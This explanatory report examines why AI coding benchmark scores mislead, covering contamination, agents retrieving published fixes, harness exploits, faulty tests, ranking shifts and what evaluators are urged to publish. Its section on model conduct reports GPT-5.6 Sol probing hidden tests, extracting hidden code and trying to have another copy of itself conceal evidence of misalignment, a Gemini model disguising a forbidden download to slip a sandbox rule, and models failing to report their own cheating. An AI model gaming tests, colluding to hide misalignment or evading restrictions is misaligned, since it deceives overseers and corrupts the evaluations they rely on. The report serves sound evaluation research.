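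Even after this, Rajan found exploits for 23 of 100 sampled V2 tasks. These are wrong patches that pass weak tests. Rajan defines them broadly, as any patch that passes the tests but behaves differently from the gold patch, so some of the differences may be harmless. Each exploit also affects only one task, so no single patch would pass the whole benchmark.

None of this work addresses contamination. The 642 tasks come from the same public set, and their fixes are still on GitHub. Claude Opus 5 resolves 99.4% of them in the sealed harness. It can't have copied the answers from the web during those runs, but it may have learned some of them in training. To find out, someone would have to test it on comparable tasks whose fixes have never been public, perhaps beginning with the startup tasks.

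### Where the remedies conflict

Keeping tasks private protects the answers but also prevents outsiders from finding mistakes. Two-thirds of SWE-bench Pro's public tasks, which anyone could examine, turned out to need repair or removal. The private tasks may well have similar faults that outsiders have had no chance to find. Roth and colleagues report that Terminal-Bench's maintainers revised 28 of its 89 tasks after a community review.

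As a compromise, CAISI suggests that evaluators publish trajectories for a representative part of the benchmark and keep the rest private. Developers could share solution files only on request, so that reviewers can use them to recognise cheating but crawlers can't collect them. Publishing trajectories has already been useful. SWE-bench's repository hosts those of leaderboard entries, so outsiders could go back and check how much the git history loophole had affected the results.

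Sealing the environment removes tools that programmers use. In CAISI's runs, agents used the internet mostly to install software packages, and on hacking tasks they also read documentation or used a public database of factored numbers. CAISI now runs coding tasks fully offline but allows package installation and selected websites for hacking tasks. That seems sensible, although an offline score is a weaker guide to how an agent will perform with a browser. Jain prefers benchmarks built from private code, where the agent can keep its tools because the web doesn't contain the answer.

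Evaluators need to state whether they allow internet access. CAISI had been running SWE-bench Verified with internet access while others ran it without, and discovered the difference only by reading their trajectories.

Written rules are a less restrictive alternative to sealing, but they are easy to get wrong. CAISI's prompt for CVE-Bench used to forbid agents from looking up any further details of a vulnerability, even though CAISI's staff thought it reasonable for agents to download the target's source code, as a human researcher would. The new prompt allows the source code and forbids published analyses and attack code. Angulo and colleagues don't accept such instructions as a safeguard, because they work only if the model follows them. CAISI recommends enforcing the rules by reviewing trajectories and failing the runs that break them.

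Anyone who finds a flaw in a public harness can fix it, but attackers can also search the code for flaws to exploit. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that people could use BenchJack to cheat on leaderboards. Hiding the grading code would slow such attacks, but CAIS could not have repaired SWE-bench Pro if its grading code had been hidden. CAISI suggests adding a few scoring checks that the agent doesn't know about, which would keep most of the code open.

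Public fixes also take time to reach everyone. SWE-bench's maintainers removed later commits from their containers, but Cursor was still using copies from before the change during its audit. CAIS sent its fixes to the project that distributes SWE-bench Pro's containers and warned that the official containers might remain unpatched. Two evaluators can therefore report scores on the same benchmark when only one has the repaired version.

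## What a leaderboard score can support

A leaderboard shows how many tasks an agent passed, but not how it passed them. If each pass is counted under its main cause, then

score = honest + recalled + retrieved + exploited + wrong but accepted

where every term is a share of all tasks. In an honest pass, the agent worked out a correct solution. Recalled, retrieved and exploited passes come from data contamination, run-time retrieval and harness exploitation. The last term covers honest attempts that were wrong but got past weak tests.

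Graders also reject some correct solutions. These don't appear in the sum, but they make the honest term smaller than it should be. The score that the agent ought to have received is therefore

fair score = honest + correct but rejected + other passes it would have earned anyway

Recalled, retrieved and exploited passes can only raise a score above the fair score. Faulty tests can raise or lower it, so a score may be about right by accident. Most studies measure one or two of these effects, on different agents and benchmarks, so a reader can't simply add up their results.

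### 55 points retrieved, 14 points lost

Retrieved passes can make up most of a score without inflating it by nearly that much. In Cursor's audit of Claude Opus 4.8 on SWE-bench Pro, the agent had retrieved the fix in 63% of its passes. Its score was 87.1%, so retrieved passes accounted for

0.63 × 87.1 ≈ 54.9 points

If the agent had needed retrieval for all of them, its score without retrieval would have been about 32%. But in the strict harness that Jain describes, the agent still scored 73.0%, a loss of 14.1 points. The share of retrieved passes that it would have earned anyway is therefore about

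1 − 14.1 / 54.9 ≈ 0.74

In tasks, the agent retrieved about 400 of its 637 passes, and the stricter harness cost it about 103 of the 637.

The 74% estimate would change if Cursor's figures were wrong. If the agent had retrieved 50% of its passes, it would have earned about 68% of those without retrieval. If 3 of the 14.1 points came from losing access to documentation, the estimate would rise to 80%. If the agent still found some fixes in the strict harness, the estimate would fall below 74%.

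It is also a net figure. Agents don't pass exactly the same tasks every time, so some tasks will have changed from fail to pass in the second run. Dan and colleagues give an example from SWE-Bench Pro Verified, a separate repair of the same benchmark. With the leaks blocked, 186 of one model's passes became failures and 15 of its failures became passes.

A study that reruns only the passes misses those gains. When Dan and colleagues blocked GitHub and reran the 351 passes with copied fixes, 237 (68%) passed again. Some of the other 114 may have failed by chance, so 68% is probably a little low, but it is close to the estimate from Cursor's data.

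Shao and colleagues examined runs on Frontier Science, where agents often found the research paper behind a question and copied its solution. Runs that closely matched the paper averaged 0.85 out of 1, compared with 0.40 for the rest. Comparing runs on the same tasks with and without the papers gave the same gap, so about half of the credit depended on finding the source. These figures should not be applied to other benchmarks, because looking up answers helps an agent less when it could have solved most of the tasks itself.

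Without a rerun, how evaluators count runs with cheating can determine the result. METR (2026) tried to measure the "time horizon" of GPT-5.6 Sol, meaning how long a task takes a human when the model succeeds at it half the time. Counting runs with cheating as failures gave 11.3 hours, and counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours. Discarding them gave 71 hours, with a confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours.

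Counting runs in which the model exploited the harness as failures assumes that it would have passed none of those tasks without the exploit, while counting them as successes assumes that it would have passed them all. Discarding the runs left METR without data on several of the long tasks that mattered most. METR does not consider any of the three resulting figures a robust measurement.

### Tests that reject good work and accept bad work

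Broken tasks would distort scores even if no agent had seen the answers or tried to cheat. For its audit of SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI selected 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and OpenAI found serious flaws in 59.4% of the 138.

Most of these flaws make correct solutions fail. In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests require implementation details that the issue doesn't specify. One task's tests import a function called `get_annotation`, a name that doesn't appear in the issue, so a correct fix that uses another name fails. In another 18.8%, the tests check for things the issue doesn't describe. For example, a task from SymPy, a mathematics library, describes one bug, but its tests cover three.

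Wang and colleagues describe OpenAI's audit as finding tests that incorrect solutions could pass. OpenAI reported nearly the reverse, that tests rejected correct solutions, which is evidence that scores were too low. The 59.4% applies only to the 138 tasks OpenAI audited. It amounts to 82 tasks, or 16.4% of the 500 in the benchmark, and OpenAI did not audit the other 362.

SWE-bench Pro has similar problems. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of the benchmark because it estimated that about 30% of the 731 public tasks are broken. Its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* explains the estimate. A review by AI agents, with a researcher making the final judgment, found 200 broken tasks. Software engineers, with five reviewing each task, found 249. In one task, the instructions show a single space at the start of a line, but the hidden tests require two.

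The engineers thought the main problem with 9.4% of the benchmark was that the tests checked too little, so an incomplete fix could pass. The AI-led review put this at 4.1%. By either count, in roughly another quarter of the benchmark, the instructions or tests could cause a correct solution to fail. An agent that failed all of those tasks could score at most about 76%. Opus 4.8 scored 87.1% in Cursor's standard run, so if OpenAI's count is right, it must have passed some of them, perhaps by guessing details missing from the instructions or copying them from the published fix.

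The later repair of the benchmark by Dan and colleagues supports the same conclusion. Of the 480 tasks they repaired or removed, 403 had the kinds of defects that make correct solutions fail, and 56 had weak tests or instructions that gave away too much. Among 27 tasks with corrected instructions, 18 had gone unsolved by every system that tried the old version, and all the leading systems now solve 15.

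Weak tests may be a bigger problem than these audits suggest. *SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) strengthened the tests for half of SWE-bench Verified. A language model wrote tests for code that the original tests had not exercised, then wrote subtly wrong patches that still passed, and more tests to catch them. The new tests rejected 2,184 (19.78%) of 11,041 previously passing patches from the 30 top-ranked agents. The leading agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%.

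Some of those rejections are debatable. One Django task asks for a change in how Django passes a password to PostgreSQL. The gold patch first converts the password to text. The 25 agent patches that don't do this fail the new test, which uses a password that isn't text. Those patches do have a bug, but the issue, as the paper summarises it, doesn't mention such passwords. The new test may therefore have the same fault that OpenAI found in the old ones, enforcing a requirement the agent wasn't given. Yu and colleagues tried to remove tests too closely tied to the gold patch, but the 16.6-point drop probably still overstates how much wrong work the leading agent got credit for.

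*AI Agent Benchmarks are Broken* gives a less debatable example. In a WebArena task, the agent had to say how long a route would take, and the grader accepted "45 + 8 minutes" when the correct answer was 63 minutes.

### When does the ranking change?

A leaderboard can have every score wrong and still put the agents in the right order. For two agents, A and B,

difference in scores = difference in fair scores + difference in errors

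If two agents' scores are both 10 points too high, the gap between them is still correct. The agents are ranked in the wrong order only if the weaker agent's score is too high by more than the stronger agent's, and the difference is larger than the true gap between them.

On SWE-bench Multilingual, Claude Opus 4.8 led Opus 4.6 by 14.83 points in Cursor's standard harness, with both models at their highest effort setting. In the strict harness, which removed access to the web and the git history, the lead shrank by about 60%, to 5.97 points. Opus 4.8 stayed in first place, but a reader who saw only the standard scores would have greatly overestimated its improvement over Opus 4.6.

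The order also changed further down the list. Composer 2.5 fell to last place, and Opus 4.6 rose from 15th to 8th of the 18 configurations. Spearman's rank correlation between Cursor's standard and strict rankings is 0.76, where 1 means the rankings are identical and around 0 means they are unrelated.

Repairing Terminal-Bench 2.0 changed the ranking much less. Buchanan, Linderman and Re, in *Benchmarks as Software*, found defects in 28 of its 89 tasks and released the corrected version as Terminal-Bench 2.1. According to Snorkel AI, changes in outside software had broken some tasks, and eight gave agents too little time, memory or computing power. Another task had instructions for a query in one database language but tests for a different one. After the repairs, the scores of 19 agents rose by up to 12 points, but the rank correlation between the old and new leaderboards was 0.958.

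| Change to the benchmark | Effect on scores | Effect on ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Strict harness for SWE-bench Multilingual | Down 0.3 to 9.1 points | Correlation 0.76 |
| Repaired tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Up by as much as 12 points | Correlation 0.958 |
| Stronger tests for SWE-bench Verified | Down 14.6 points on average | Top agent fell to 5th |

The difference probably arises because every agent tends to fail a broken task, whereas retrieval depends on what each agent does. Stronger tests reordered the top of SWE-bench Verified mainly because the leaders were so close. The first-placed agent was only 1.4 points ahead of the second, and it lost 4.6 points more than the second when the tests improved.

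Retrieval was very uneven in a smaller test by Superconductor, a company that builds coding benchmarks from its customers' own code. Rajendhran's *Preventing agents from cheating on our custom SWE-Bench* describes an audit of 339 attempts to reproduce ten changes that the company's developers had already made. The agent found the developers' solution in 49 attempts, reusing it directly in 32 and relying on it to write its own in the other 17. Grok 4.5 accounted for 20 of the 49.

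Superconductor then deleted the later git history, blocked GitHub and repeated the affected attempts. The top-ranked agent, Grok 4.5 at its highest effort setting in Cursor, fell to 8th place, and Composer 2.5 fell from 8th to 16th. Luck could explain part of these drops, since there were only ten changes to reproduce, and the company was advertising its own service. But seven of the top agent's attempts had used the developers' solution, so a large fall is not surprising.

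The test also shows a limit of benchmarks built from a company's own code. Even if the answers aren't on the public web, an agent may find them in the company's repository, where it is working.

### Are the scores worthless?

Leaderboard scores can contain information even when the harness can be exploited. Wang and colleagues argue that exploits make reported numbers untrustworthy because people who rely on a score have no principled way to separate solved tasks from exploited ones, which is a fair criticism of a bare percentage from a weak harness. But in Cursor's comparison, the same seven configurations took the top seven places in both harnesses. On the sealed SWE-Bench Pro V2, 11 systems still solve between 87.2% and 99.4% of the tasks. Memory may have helped them, but retrieval and the known exploits can't explain scores that high.

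The inflation varies too much for evaluators to estimate it and subtract it from a score. For Opus 4.8 alone, the loss on SWE-bench Multilingual ranged from 3.8 to 9.1 points depending on the effort setting. A correction based on one set of runs may therefore be badly wrong for the next.

Rerunning the agent in a repaired harness, as IQuestLab did with its coding model, works better. This can correct for retrieval and known exploits but not for memorised answers, and the available estimates of their effect are rough. The number of affected tasks is also a poor guide to how much memorisation inflates the score. Chen and colleagues found signs of leakage on far more tasks than the agents stopped solving when the code was disguised.

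Leaderboard scores best support comparisons between agents that ran in the same audited harness, with similar scaffolds and enough time. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, Buchanan and colleagues found that replacing the Codex scaffold with Terminus 2 lowered the same OpenAI model's accuracy by up to 29.9 points. The gap closed when they allowed more time per task. Dan and colleagues found smaller effects when they ran three open models in three scaffolds each. Two of the models varied by less than 2 points, and the third by 7.5.

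Small score gaps aren't meaningful even when models share a harness. Claude Opus 5 leads SWE-Bench Pro V2 with 99.4%, two tasks ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 at 99.1%. Dan and colleagues say such differences at the top don't reflect differences in capability. When a benchmark is nearly solved, close overall scores can also mask large gaps on the hardest tasks. GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 3.8 Flash are 2 points apart on the full set, but Astra solved 46 of the 51 hardest tasks and Gemini solved 30.

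Models trained on different data may have memorised different numbers of the benchmark's answers, and sealing the harness can't correct for that. A comparison between two models is therefore safest when the gap between their scores is large, the harness is sealed and the tasks are new to both.

For someone choosing between two agents, a sound comparison may be enough. Other decisions depend on how capable an agent is in absolute terms. METR had to judge whether GPT-5.6 Sol could fully automate AI research, and a ranking would not have settled that. Because its own measurement had become unreliable, METR relied on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend. A score can support a claim about absolute capability if the tasks are unpublished, the environment is sealed and experts have checked the tests, but few leaderboards meet all three conditions.

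### What cheating shows about a model's conduct

A recalled answer is evidence about the developer's training data, but it reveals very little about how the model behaves. Exploiting a harness is behavior, and the model might take similar shortcuts in ordinary work, where there may be no grader and nobody reading the trajectory.

METR reports that GPT-5.6 Sol hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to find out what a task's hidden tests contained. In another task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. OpenAI also told METR about incidents inside the company, including some in which the model tried to have another copy of itself conceal evidence of misalignment.

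METR nevertheless found it reassuring that this behaviour was so open and that OpenAI had caught and reported it. It would worry more about a future model that misbehaved much less, because that model might have learned to avoid detection. A low cheating rate is therefore better evidence that the score is valid than that the model is trustworthy. OpenAI had the right to approve METR's post before publication, but METR says the review did not change its conclusions.

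Evaluators cannot rely on models to report their own cheating. AISI found that models did not reliably report it when asked and often did not mention it in their reasoning.

Whether an agent behaved well and whether its score is accurate are separate questions. In a sealed run of SWE-Bench Pro V2, a Gemini model disguised a forbidden download request as traffic to the one address it was allowed to contact. The harness refused the request, so the score was unaffected, but the attempt is still useful evidence about the model's conduct. On another benchmark, WildClawBench, Shao and colleagues found that an empty submission received full credit, so the score was wrong even though the agent had done nothing devious.

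Evaluators should publish the rate of attempted cheating separately, as well as deducting successful cases from the score. These rates differ greatly between models in Gray Swan's tracker, so buyers can learn something from them that a pass rate doesn't show, though only about how the models behave in tests.

### What to publish with a score

Evaluators don't yet have a settled standard for reporting scores. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which asked for comments on a draft guide until March 2026, describes consistent practices as only beginning to emerge. The errors described above suggest what a useful report would include:

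- The exact version of the benchmark and harness, and any tasks that the evaluator left out.
- The scaffold, prompt, effort setting and time limit.
- What the agent could reach during the run, including the web and the git history.
- How many trajectories people or models reviewed for cheating, what they found, and how the score changes if runs with cheating count as passes or failures.
- The dates of the tasks and of the model's training data, with separate scores for tasks that the model may have memorised.
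- The trajectories themselves, or at least a representative sample.

Some evaluators already do parts of this. Epoch AI labels SWE-bench Verified "Flawed" but still reports it, and says it uses only the 484 tasks it could validate on its own systems. It also discloses that it upgraded its scaffold in February 2026, so readers know not to compare scores from before and after that date. METR's three time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol are a good example of how to report cheating, because readers can see how much the result depends on how cheating is treated.

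Version numbers can show which old scores are still comparable. Since version 4.0, a change in the first number of a Terminal-Bench version has meant that agents must run the tasks again, for example because the task set or time limits are different. A change in the second number means that evaluators can keep the old runs but must grade them again, perhaps because the team has closed an exploit. If only the third number changes, the old scores stand. Version 4.0 itself required new runs. The team fixed 19 tasks and removed eight, two of them because their solutions had become public.

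Companies won't always publish trajectories, because these can reveal trade secrets or the contents of a private test set. NIST suggests that companies can still describe their methods, which may give outsiders some confidence in the results. But without the trajectories, readers can't check whether a particular pass was earned and have to trust the evaluator.
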